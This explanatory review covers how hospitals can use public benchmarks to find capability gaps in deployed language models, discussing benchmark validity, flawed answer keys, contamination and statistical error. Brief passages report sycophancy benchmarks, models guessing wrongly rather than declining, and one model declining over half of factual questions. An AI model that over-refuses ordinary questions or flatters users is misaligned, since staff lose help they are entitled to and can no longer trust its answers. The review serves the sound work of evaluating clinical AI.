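# Using Public General and Clinical Benchmarks to Find Capability Gaps in Deployed Language Models

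## What benchmarks can add to the monitoring of a deployed model

Large language models learn from very large collections of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents and follow written instructions. Hospitals use them to draft discharge summaries, turn recorded consultations into notes and reply to patients' messages. A hospital that deploys a model needs to monitor it, which means continually collecting and reviewing evidence of whether it still works well.

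A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. General benchmarks test an ability that many fields need, such as reading long documents or following instructions. Clinical benchmarks consist of medical questions, conversations, records or workflows. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Bang, 2025) found 39 clinical benchmarks in a search that ran to August 2025. Of these, 21 tested medical knowledge, 15 tested something closer to practice and three mixed the two. The items come with answers or marking criteria, so a hospital can run a public benchmark without labelling its own data. The proposal is therefore to supplement monitoring with benchmarks, to find out which of a model's abilities are weak.

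### Three formats

The first clinical benchmarks for language models were mostly multiple-choice exams. The best known, MedQA, comes from *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020). Its questions were collected from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 set aside for testing, and each has one right answer and three wrong ones. One question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He had unprotected sex on a recent trip, his urine contains white blood cells, and a urine culture is negative. The right answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, and the other options are lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

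The MedQA score is the percentage of right answers, and guessing yields about 25%. The best system of 2020 reached 36.7% on the English questions. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) cites OpenAI models that score above 95%. Scores this close to the maximum no longer separate good models, a problem researchers call saturation. MedQA can still expose a model that lacks basic medical knowledge, and *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, still includes its American questions.

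In a second format, the model writes free text and a grader scores it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health. The model being tested writes the next reply, and another language model, called an LLM judge, applies the rubric. According to Bang, 262 physicians from 26 specialties developed the criteria. Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks which medicine to give. The rubric might award five points for telling the parent to seek medical care at once and three for asking whether the baby is feeding, and deduct four for recommending aspirin. A reply that only tells the parent to seek care at once would score five out of eight. Rubrics can reward a good answer in any wording, but the score then depends on the judge's marking as well as on the model's answer.

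Agent benchmarks test whether a model can carry out a sequence of actions with software tools. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) consists of 300 tasks, written by two physicians, in a simulated hospital record system with 100 patients. In one task, the agent must look up a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below a threshold, order a replacement dose of 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 of the shortfall. With a threshold of 3.5, a reading of 3.2 calls for an order of 30 milliequivalents. The agent gets one attempt, and a program checks the content of the order, but the simulated system never carries it out. *PhysicianBench* (2026) has longer tasks and also checks the state of the record after the agent has acted.

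### The model and the system around it

A hospital's deployed system includes the model, its prompt, the documents it retrieves, its tools, its interface and its users. Published benchmark scores usually come from running a model with the tester's own prompt and tools. Each MedAgentBench task combines a clinician's instruction with context that the hospital's administrators would supply, such as the local code for a magnesium test or the dosing rule for potassium. A model that succeeds with one context can fail with another.

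The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in its March 2026 report on monitoring AI systems (AI 800-4) that models often sit inside larger systems and workflows, which benchmarks do not currently measure. A retrieval tool may make up for a weakness found by benchmarking the model alone or, if badly built, introduce errors that no test of the model alone can reveal. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google and outside researchers, accordingly separates evaluation of the base model from evaluation of the product and from monitoring after release.

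A task is one concrete use of a model, such as drafting discharge summaries in one hospital, while a capability is an ability that many tasks draw on, such as summarising. One task may need several capabilities. Public benchmarks are better suited to measuring capabilities than tasks, because their items seldom come from the ward where the system runs.

### Why evidence from daily use is thin

Somebody has to read the patient's chart to find out whether a summary left out an allergy. NIST, which held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, lists the lack of such labelled data among the main barriers to monitoring, since labels for live outputs are often late, expensive or nonexistent. Organisations also lack agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when a change should trigger a review. User feedback is a poor substitute for labels. One workshop participant expected most people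 to ignore pop-up surveys, and those who did answer to be the unhappy ones.

Hospitals hear about serious failures through complaints and through reports of sentinel events, which are unexpected events that cause a patient grave harm. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues doubt that these signals are enough, partly because users change their prompts and expectations as they get used to a model. Many errors are also rare in any single task. If a model occasionally omits something in each of a dozen uses, the staff responsible for each use will see only a few slips that seem unrelated.

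The vendor may also change the model itself by altering its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the hospital may not always know. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, suggest specifying a locked version of the model in an evaluation, but the result may not hold for the next version.

### Monitoring by capability

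*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, preprint, November 2025) argues that hospitals' monitoring methods were developed for a different kind of software. A traditional medical prediction model is trained on labelled records from a defined population to do one job, such as predicting sepsis. Its developers assume that future patients will resemble those in the training data. But patients and outcomes change over time and differ between hospitals, so the model's performance will eventually decline. It therefore makes sense to monitor each such model for drift, which is a difference between current data or results and those on which the model was built.

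A general language model has no comparable starting point. Nobody trained it on a particular hospital's patients or for a particular clinical task, its training data are vast and often undisclosed, and most clinical uses probably lie outside them. Kellogg and colleagues conclude that a hospital cannot assume that a change in population will make performance decline. They expect performance to vary with prompts, new medical knowledge, cultural change and the setting of use. This is a reason not to rely on the old method alone, but changes in the input remain a concern. Kellogg and colleagues also expect models to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict, and they keep "feature drift" on their list of things to monitor.

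Their remedy is to monitor together all tasks that use the same model and draw on the same capability. They propose eight capability families:

- summarisation
- information extraction
- classification
- decision support and question answering
- simplification, such as rewriting a letter in plain language
- translation
- information retrieval
- safety guardrails

In the peer-reviewed version, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in May, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) rearrange the list into ten capabilities in three new families: content transformation, clinical knowledge, and governance, which covers checks on facts, safety and tone. Both versions describe the list as preliminary or incomplete.

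The preprint sets out which of nine dimensions deserve priority for each capability. It lists benchmarks as an automated metric for four of the dimensions. The other five, which include style, equity between patient groups and cost, rely on measures such as readability scores, LLM judges and the rate at which staff accept or edit the output.

| Dimension | Benchmarks named | Capability families with priority |
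|---|---|---|
| Information quality and accuracy | Medical knowledge | All eight |
| Reasoning | Medical reasoning | Decision support, information retrieval |
| Sycophancy and refusal | Sycophancy | Decision support, information retrieval, safety guardrails |
| Toxicity | Toxicity and bias | Summarisation, decision support, simplification, translation, information retrieval |

Sycophancy here means excessive agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy or safety. The table lists types of benchmarks rather than specific tests, and every row also lists an LLM judge.

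Kellogg and colleagues write in one sentence that existing general and clinical benchmarks, "while imperfect, can also supplement real-world monitoring" by identifying gaps in performance within specific capabilities. They cite *When helpfulness backfires* by Chen and colleagues (2025), an experiment on sycophancy in answers to medical requests; a 2025 survey of language model benchmarks by Ni and colleagues; and DR.BENCH, a 2023 benchmark of diagnostic reasoning by Gao and colleagues. The peer-reviewed version keeps the sentence but cites only the survey. These works support the idea that tests can expose weaknesses in models, but none is a study of a hospital that ran a benchmark, found a gap and then confirmed it in its own system. The sentence is therefore best read as a reasonable suggestion.

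Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues similarly call fixed test sets a necessary starting point but insufficient for validating real-world performance. NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 announcement of a draft guide, that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Many hospitals fit that description. For small organisations, Kellogg and colleagues instead suggest a "lite" version of monitoring that covers safety guardrails and summarisation through simple sampling and manual review.

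### What counts as a gap

A capability gap is a shortfall against a reference, so what a hospital finds depends on the reference it picks. McKinney and colleagues name three common aims of an evaluation: to show a minimum level of performance, to compare models with one another, or to compare a model with a human clinician. They add that repeated testing can reveal changes in a model's responses, which makes the same system at an earlier date a fourth reference.

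The MedAgentBench results show that finding a gap can depend on which scores are compared and what standard is used. The results are now dated, as they cover models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 completed 69.67% of all tasks, more than any other model that Jiang and colleagues tested, so a comparison of overall scores would have shown no gap. It completed 85.33% of tasks that involved looking up information, compared with 52.67% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But on tasks that required an action, such as placing an order, Claude completed 54% and Gemini 71.33%. A hospital that wanted a model to prepare orders would therefore have found Claude 17 points behind Gemini. If the hospital had required a score of 95% before allowing this use, both models would have failed.

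No benchmark can supply that 95%. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want clinical and development teams to set pass marks together, based on the risk of each application. An earlier version of the model is an easier reference because the items and scoring stay the same. Even then, the hospital has to allow for sampling error and for how a model's answers to the same question can vary.

### Three summarisation tasks in one hospital

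Kellogg and colleagues illustrate their approach with a hypothetical hospital that uses one model to summarize hospital stays, write notes from recorded consultations, and draft discharge instructions for patients. Reviewers occasionally flag missing information in each task, but no single task shows a clear trend. When the hospital pools the flags from all three, staff see a pattern and trace the omissions to inputs above a certain length. They add a step that shortens the input, which fixes the problem for all three tasks.

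The paper gives no numbers, so these are invented. Suppose reviewers check 100 outputs a month from each of three tasks, and two in 100 normally lack something important. One month they find five in each task. For any one task, chance alone produces five or more in about one month out of 20. At least one of the three would therefore raise a false alarm about every seventh month, and staff would soon start ignoring the alarms. The pooled count is 15 where six is normal, and chance produces a count that high less than twice in 1,000 months. Pooling also gives the reviewers more cases in which to look for a common feature.

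Pooling helps only when the tasks share the fault. If a badly worded prompt had affected the discharge instructions alone, the omission counts for the three tasks would have been five, two and two. A total of nine where six is normal occurs by chance in about one month out of seven, so the pooled figure would have been weaker evidence than the count for the single task. Kellogg and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They advise staff to check that a failure comes from the model and not from the surrounding software, and they would still monitor the riskiest uses separately.

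The hypothetical hospital runs no benchmark, so the rest of this example is added here to illustrate where one could be used. The kinds of benchmark that the preprint's table lists for summarisation would not have helped much, because they test medical knowledge, toxicity and bias. The English questions in MedQA average about 117 tokens (words or parts of words), so they cannot reveal a fault that appears only in long records. A public long-document test would suit the problem better, such as one that places known facts in documents of different lengths and checks whether the model can report them.

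Suppose the hospital runs the test on the version of the model that it uses, and the model's output contains 97% of the facts from documents of up to 30,000 tokens but only 80% from documents of 100,000. The hospital could have obtained this result before the model summarized its first patient's chart, without labelling any errors in its own data. It would next check its logs for the share of real inputs above 30,000 tokens, and ask clinicians to compare a sample of the summaries of those inputs with the charts. This comparison is local validation, which means testing a system on an institution's own cases and workflow. If the clinicians also find omissions, the hospital has reason to shorten its inputs. It can repeat the public test whenever it suspects that the vendor has changed the model.

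The model might also pass the test at every length while the omissions continue. The cause would then more likely be the prompt, or software that cuts off long records before they reach the model. But the test may also have been too easy. A model can be good at finding a planted fact and still be bad at deciding which of 200 facts a family doctor needs to know, because that takes more judgement.

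## What a benchmark score can and cannot show in principle

A benchmark's label, such as "summarisation", does not establish what the benchmark measures. Psychologists have long faced this problem because they measure constructs, which are things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. They treat a test as valid to the extent that its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to medical benchmarks. Its running example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s that measures the severity of depression.

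### Types of validity

Content validity is the degree to which the items represent the whole subject. The Beck inventory fully covers six of the nine criteria for depression in the third edition of the American diagnostic manual, partly covers changes in sleep and eating, and omits agitation. Benchmarks can have similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle larger ones. A set of discharge summaries drawn only from short surgical stays would have the same flaw.

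Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with an outside measure, called the criterion. It is concurrent if both measurements happen at about the same time, as when researchers compared adolescents' scores on the Beck inventory with diagnoses from another established instrument. It is predictive if the criterion comes later, as when researchers compared answers to the inventory's question about suicide with later suicide attempts and deaths. For a benchmark of diagnostic questions, Alaa and colleagues suggest accuracy on real patients' cases as the criterion. In a small check of MedQA against hospital records, they found only a modest correlation, and the models they tested are now old.

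Construct validity is the degree to which differences in scores come from the construct the test is meant to measure. Scores should correlate with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and less with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). A depression questionnaire that gave high scores to anyone with a painful physical illness would lack discriminant validity.

Since the late 1980s, many theorists have treated the different types of validity as evidence for construct validity, and have held that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. So although a low score on MedQA can reveal a lack of basic knowledge, a high score is poor evidence that a model can manage patients.

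Benchmark developers often don't show that their tests measure what they claim to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, which scored 56 medical benchmarks against a checklist. They judged that 54% gave a compelling analysis of content validity and 38% used highly realistic scenarios. These judgements are partly subjective, since a language model proposed the scores and three researchers then adjusted them.

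Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals compare a public benchmark with their own records. Each hospital would publish only the resulting validity score, so no patient data would leave the hospital.

### Whether capabilities can be told apart

Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring by capability, which requires benchmarks with discriminant validity. If a "reasoning" test and a "knowledge" test actually measure the same thing, a hospital cannot tell from a low score on one of them which ability is weak.

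In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 general benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Capability benchmarks for different concepts often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks for the same concept did, though summarisation was an exception. When they analysed individual answers, they similarly found that a single underlying ability predicted models' answers to reasoning and knowledge questions about as well as two separate abilities did.

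Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and some seemed to measure something other than what the label named. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Accordingly, model rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks better than rankings on other bias benchmarks.

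This weakens but does not refute the case for reading a set of capability scores as a profile. The models ranged from very small to very large, and larger models tend to be better at everything, which raises all the correlations. Desai and colleagues did not remove this general factor. Height and weight also correlate strongly across a population, yet a doctor can still find that one patient is underweight. Likewise, a single model may have a real gap in one capability, but a hospital needs more than a low score under a particular label to show it.

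### Format, prompt and grader

The answer format can change a benchmark score substantially. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models from six providers the same 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Removing the options lowered mean accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. MedGemma 4B and 27B, the only specialised medical models in the group, had the largest drops, of 40.0 and 37.6 points.

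Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects the ability to use the options, by eliminating implausible ones or recognising the right one. That is probably true, but the drop in score when the options are removed overstates the effect, because some exam questions make little sense without them. One question in the set asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth, and a model answering freely could write many true statements that do not match the answer key.

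Formatting rules can also lower a score. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require structured output, such as a particular data format. A model may give the right dose and still lose the point because of a misplaced bracket. They recommend testing formatting separately or allowing retries.

The prompt can affect how models rank on a benchmark. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. On ten shared benchmarks, the two studies ranked models similarly, with a mean correlation of 0.74 (1 would be perfect agreement). On four others, where a program compares a freely written answer with the key, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the newer study's did not. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the figures are rough, but Desai and colleagues dropped the four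 benchmarks from their main analysis because of this disagreement.

LLM judges are known to react to the length and presentation of an answer and to favour text from similar models. A judge can be reliable on narrow questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. An outside expert, a veterinarian, agreed with 49 of 50 other verdicts. However, comparing a short answer with a key is easier than grading a discharge summary.

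Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). They could predict how closely two benchmarks' rankings agreed better from whether both used an LLM judge than from whether both were meant to measure the same concept. If a model does badly on three rubric benchmarks, the common cause may therefore be how it writes for judges. A hospital that wants to confirm a gap should choose a second test with a different format and grader.

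### Wrong answer keys

Medical question sets contain errors that a clinician would easily notice. The physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* found a MedQA question that refers to a missing "summary above". The same physician found a question in MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams, whose four options are only the letters A to D. Medical students who screened questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) threw out one about the cranial nerve used in chewing because the recorded answer was wrong.

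The best-documented case is MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical scores from patients' notes. Its developers used GPT-4, then a leading model, to extract the facts behind the answer key. For *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had a newer model recompute the 1,047 test answers five times each without seeing the originals. They estimate that at least 27% of the original answers were wrong or could not be computed from the note. In one case, GPT-4 apparently mistook a haemoglobin value for albumin. In another, the question asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

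Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. They agreed with the new key in 37 cases and with the old one in 10. These 50 were chosen for the size of the disagreement, so the old key's overall accuracy is much higher than 10 out of 50. Ye and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old key and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new one. A hospital that used the original version and required 80% would have found a gap in medical calculation that came mostly from errors in the answer key. The benchmark's developers have since released corrected versions, so a hospital should record which version it ran.

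Wrong answer keys do less damage to rankings, because they usually lower all models' scores by about the same amount. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions, out of 3,076 in four medical benchmarks, on which all 12 models were marked wrong. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. They used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the keys of these questions and of 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. The audit flagged 125 keys as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Removing those questions did not change the order of the 12 models. Some of the 125 keys may still be right, because models trained on similar data can share a mistake and no clinician ruled on the keys.

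### Contamination and saturation

Contamination means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable to it. Chen and colleagues found that the developers of 49 of 56 medical benchmarks did nothing to address it, although they could have withheld items or inserted a marker string that AI companies can use to exclude the file from training.

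Outsiders can seldom inspect training data, so they look for traces of it in a model's behaviour. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for about a quarter of the questions and the weakest for 9.3%. Models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. This 7.4-point gap grew to 14.5 points when the options were withheld.

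Some of this advantage must arise because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct. Even if memory explained the whole 7.4-point advantage, it would add less than two points to the overall score of a model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions. But the probe can miss contamination, since a model may remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question from the options.

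*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of four models that answer questions about medical images, reports a negative result for contamination on three benchmarks. The current medical evidence does not suggest that contamination accounts for most of a high score, but it is still a risk to check for each model and test.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out mathematically how contamination and saturation reduce the value of a score. In their theoretical model, a score is

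*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* a systematic bias, *ε* random noise and *B* the validity of the benchmark. If *B* halves, the noise doubles. Each item contributes to *B* in proportion to

*φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the item's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best current models. The function *φ* is largest when *θ* equals *c*, since an item that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, cannot distinguish between models. The term *z* measures, from 0 to 1, how predictable contamination or deliberate preparation has made the item. An item with a *z* of 0.5 contributes half as much as a fresh one.

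In Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, all 12 models answered the same 1,448 of the 3,076 questions correctly and missed the same 107, so only about half of the questions separated any of the models. But saturation depends on which models a hospital is considering. The best models all score around 94% on MedQA, while the exam still helps in choosing between two small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, Qwen 3.5 9B (91.9%) and Llama 3.1 8B (67.5%).

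### What a fail and a pass are worth

A hospital can learn more from a failed benchmark than from a passed one, because a model can pass by memorising the answers, while a failure may mean that it lacks a capability. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when this is true. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a gap before any test. A model with the gap fails the test 90% of the time. A model without it fails 30% of the time, because of wrong answer keys, an awkward format or bad luck. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the gap, and 180 of these fail. Of the 800 without it, 240 fail. So 180 of the 420 models that fail have the gap (43%), compared with 20 of the 580 that pass (3%).

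The odds that the model has a gap start at 1 to 4. A fail triples them to 3 to 4, which is a reason to look further, though the model is still more likely than not to be sound. A pass divides the starting odds by seven, so it is the stronger evidence here.

If contamination has let models with the gap memorise enough answers to fail only 40% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model has the gap from 0.20 to just 0.18. The table gives two more cases.

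| Invented case | Fails with the gap | Fails without the gap | Chance of a gap after a fail | Chance of a gap after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 90% | 30% | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Contamination hides gaps | 40% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Contamination also helps sound models | 40% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Wrong answer keys | 90% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The third case is the only one in which a fail is more than slightly stronger evidence than a pass. There, a fail multiplies the odds of a gap by four, while a pass divides them by 1.5. The common assumption that a fail is stronger evidence therefore holds for a test that sound models rarely fail and that misses many real gaps. It is wrong for a test with a bad answer key, because most of the models that fail have no real gap.

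If a model that failed the first test also fails a second with the same error rates, the chance of a gap rises from 0.43 to 0.69. This assumes that the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, which is a poor assumption if they share a format, a judge or a set of source questions.

### Sampling error in subscores

Even a perfect test contains only a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked. For a score *p* on *n* independent items, the usual approximation to the 95% margin of error is

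1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 90% on 500 items has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. A score of 70% on 30 items has a margin of about 16 points, so the model's true level could plausibly be from 54% to 86%. Searches for capability gaps typically rely on small samples like the second, because they split a benchmark into small categories. A category would need about 320 items to reduce the margin at 70% to five points.

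Many published results omit the margin of error. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nananukul and Kejriwal give intervals, but those of the four leading models they tested overlap on every benchmark, so the order of these four is not settled.

False alarms also add up across categories, as they did across the hypothetical hospital's three summarisation tasks. Suppose a hospital compares 20 subscores with a reference and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison. If the model has no gaps and the categories are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real figure is likely to be lower because subscores from the same model usually rise and fall together somewhat, but a hospital that simply picks the lowest subscore will still often mistake random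 variation for a gap.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Testing each category at the resulting 0.25% level brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but it also makes real gaps harder to find. For the 30-item category with a score of 70%, the margin grows from 16 points to about 25.

A second test set is often the better remedy. The hospital uses the first round to flag possible gaps, then retests only the flagged categories on new items. A category without a gap has a 5% chance of being flagged in each round, so it has a 0.25% chance of being flagged in both. Retesting also corrects for exaggerated gaps, because the lowest of 20 subscores is usually low partly by chance and tends to rise on new items.

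Confidence intervals account only for sampling error. For a score of 66% on the 887 MedCalc-Bench items that Ye and colleagues regraded, the sampling margin is about three points, but wrong answer keys shifted the scores by 16 to 23 points. More items from the same source would have narrowed the interval without moving it closer to the true score.

### Choosing candidates, certifying readiness and looking for weaknesses

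Zhang, Jeong and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2026), that benchmarks should serve only to identify candidate models or methods, never to justify deployment. They observe that many models with top scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have brought real clinical benefits. They want more prospective studies, which follow a system's performance in use from a planned starting point, as evidence of readiness, and policies that reward such studies.

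One version of the abstract states that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness, and the other that they "fundamentally cannot" establish it. The first claim is about existing benchmarks, so better ones could make it untrue. The second claim, which applies to any benchmark, is more convincing, because a fixed set of items cannot include the hospital's own users and so cannot show, for example, whether staff notice the system's errors. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) similarly argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can test all the assumptions that link it to clinical use, but it still calls benchmarks a necessary indicator of performance.

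One defence of supplementing monitoring with benchmarks is that looking for a weakness requires less evidence than certifying readiness, since a score's validity depends on how it is used. To certify a model based on a benchmark, a hospital has to assume that the score predicts what will happen to patients. If the hospital is instead looking for weaknesses and finds a low score on long documents, it only has to decide whether clinicians should read 50 summaries of long records. If they read them and the benchmark turns out to be wrong, they have lost a few hours.

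The reply is sound but limited, and the observation about modest scores also weakens it. If models with mediocre scores have helped patients, then some of the gaps that benchmarks find will not matter in practice, and a hospital could spend its reviewers' time on the wrong ones. The reply also covers only the weaknesses that a test finds. If a hospital gets good scores in all 20 categories and therefore cuts back its chart reviews, it is still using the benchmark to certify the model.

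## General benchmarks and methods for profiling weaknesses

A hospital that uses benchmarks only to find weaknesses still has to choose which abilities to test. Most of the uses on Kellogg and colleagues' list depend on at least one of four abilities, all covered by public benchmarks: using long inputs, staying faithful to a source text, declining to answer when the model lacks the knowledge to do so, and working in languages other than English.

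### Long inputs

RULER, a benchmark from 2024, hides facts in long filler text. In its simplest task, one sentence in a long run of essays gives a "magic number" for a named thing, and the model must report the number. The score is the share of hidden facts that appear in the output. A program generates the items, so a tester can make them any length. HELMET, another long-input benchmark, adds more realistic tasks, such as summarising long documents.

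Developers of small models still report both RULER and HELMET scores. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) gives RULER averages of 80.2 for OLMo-3-7B and 78.6 for SmolLM3-3B on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. A hospital could run either model on its own computers. An intermediate version of the Instella model averaged 83.9 on RULER, with its score falling from 89.3 at the shortest of four input lengths to 76.4 at the longest. The same version averaged 43.7 on HELMET, so a pass mark for one test can't be used for the other. Further training on science and mathematics lowered its scores on both tests, which shows how an update can improve one ability at the expense of another.

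Finding one planted sentence is easier than reading a hospital record, which may contain ten similar progress notes and a dozen potassium results. MRCR is closer to reading such a record. The model receives a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as for a poem about the same animal, and must reproduce the answer to a particular one. *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, a review from August 2026, reports that the budget model Luna scored 41.3% and the flagship Sol 91.5%, although Luna came close to Sol on most other tests. A hospital that switched from Sol to Luna might not notice a difference until someone gave Luna a long record.

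*LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, found a similar split between leading commercial models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most models scored above 70% with 8,000 tokens of context. The gap appeared at around 32,000 tokens, and at greater lengths the commercial models were two to three times as accurate as the open-weight ones.

A model's performance on a long input depends on more than the input's length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on inputs of 128,000 tokens, but all of them did badly once the researchers made the questions harder. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on long lists of rows. At the greatest length, the models did worse when the rows were in order but unnumbered than when they were shuffled but numbered. Laboratory results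 may reach a model as an unnumbered list.

A newer model can also perform worse than its predecessor. On questions about long online discussions in *LongSocialBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 54.4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, averaged 45.7. With a prompt to reason step by step, the difference shrank to about three points. Among clinical uses, summarizing a long hospital stay is most at risk from a gap in this ability.

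### Faithfulness to a source text

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's long answers stay within a document supplied in the prompt. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 1,719 items, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields including medicine and law.

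In an invented example, the document is a leaflet about a blood thinner, and the request is to list the foods the patient should avoid. If the model adds a food that is not in the leaflet, the answer fails, even if the advice is medically sound. Three LLM judges from rival companies first decide whether the answer meets the request, then whether the document supports its content. Without the first step, a model could score well by writing almost nothing.

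Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best early score, 83.6%, but that score is a poor guide to the models of 2026. Google's researchers have since published a broader suite, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). A hospital with a small model of its own can run the 860 public items. The organisers keep the other 859 private, which protects them from contamination.

A model that adds unsupported statements is dangerous when it drafts discharge summaries or turns consultations into notes, because an invented drug can pass from one record to the next. However, faithfulness tests mainly detect additions. A summary that leaves out an allergy may contain nothing false, so a hospital needs a separate check for omissions.

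### Declining to answer

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including health. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which used the benchmark this May, gives the example of a question about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. The prompt instructs the model to say so if it does not know the answer, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

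The main score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

so declining costs nothing and a wrong guess costs as much as a right answer earns. Results for two small models from another test, *KGHaluBench* (2026), show why this matters. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both answered 38.80% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary accuracy score would rank them equal. But Llama gave wrong answers to 30.00% and declined the rest, while Gemma gave wrong answers to 58.67% and declined fewer than 3%. By the formula above, Llama would score about 9 and Gemma about −20.

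*AA-Omniscience* found that two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2, did badly on its benchmark because they guessed too often, despite doing well on a broad index of ability. A model can also decline too often. In *KGHaluBench*, the smaller gpt-oss-20B declined 55.93% of questions, a rate that would frustrate a pharmacist using it as an assistant.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that do not exist. Llama 3.1 8B treated them as real in 7.3% of cases, Qwen 2.5 in 9.1%, Mistral in 33.9% and Gemma 3 in 73.3%. Models made this mistake in 33.4% of cases when asked what the thing meant, but in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. This is a problem for medicine because a nurse who mistypes a drug's name will ask for the dose, not whether the drug exists.

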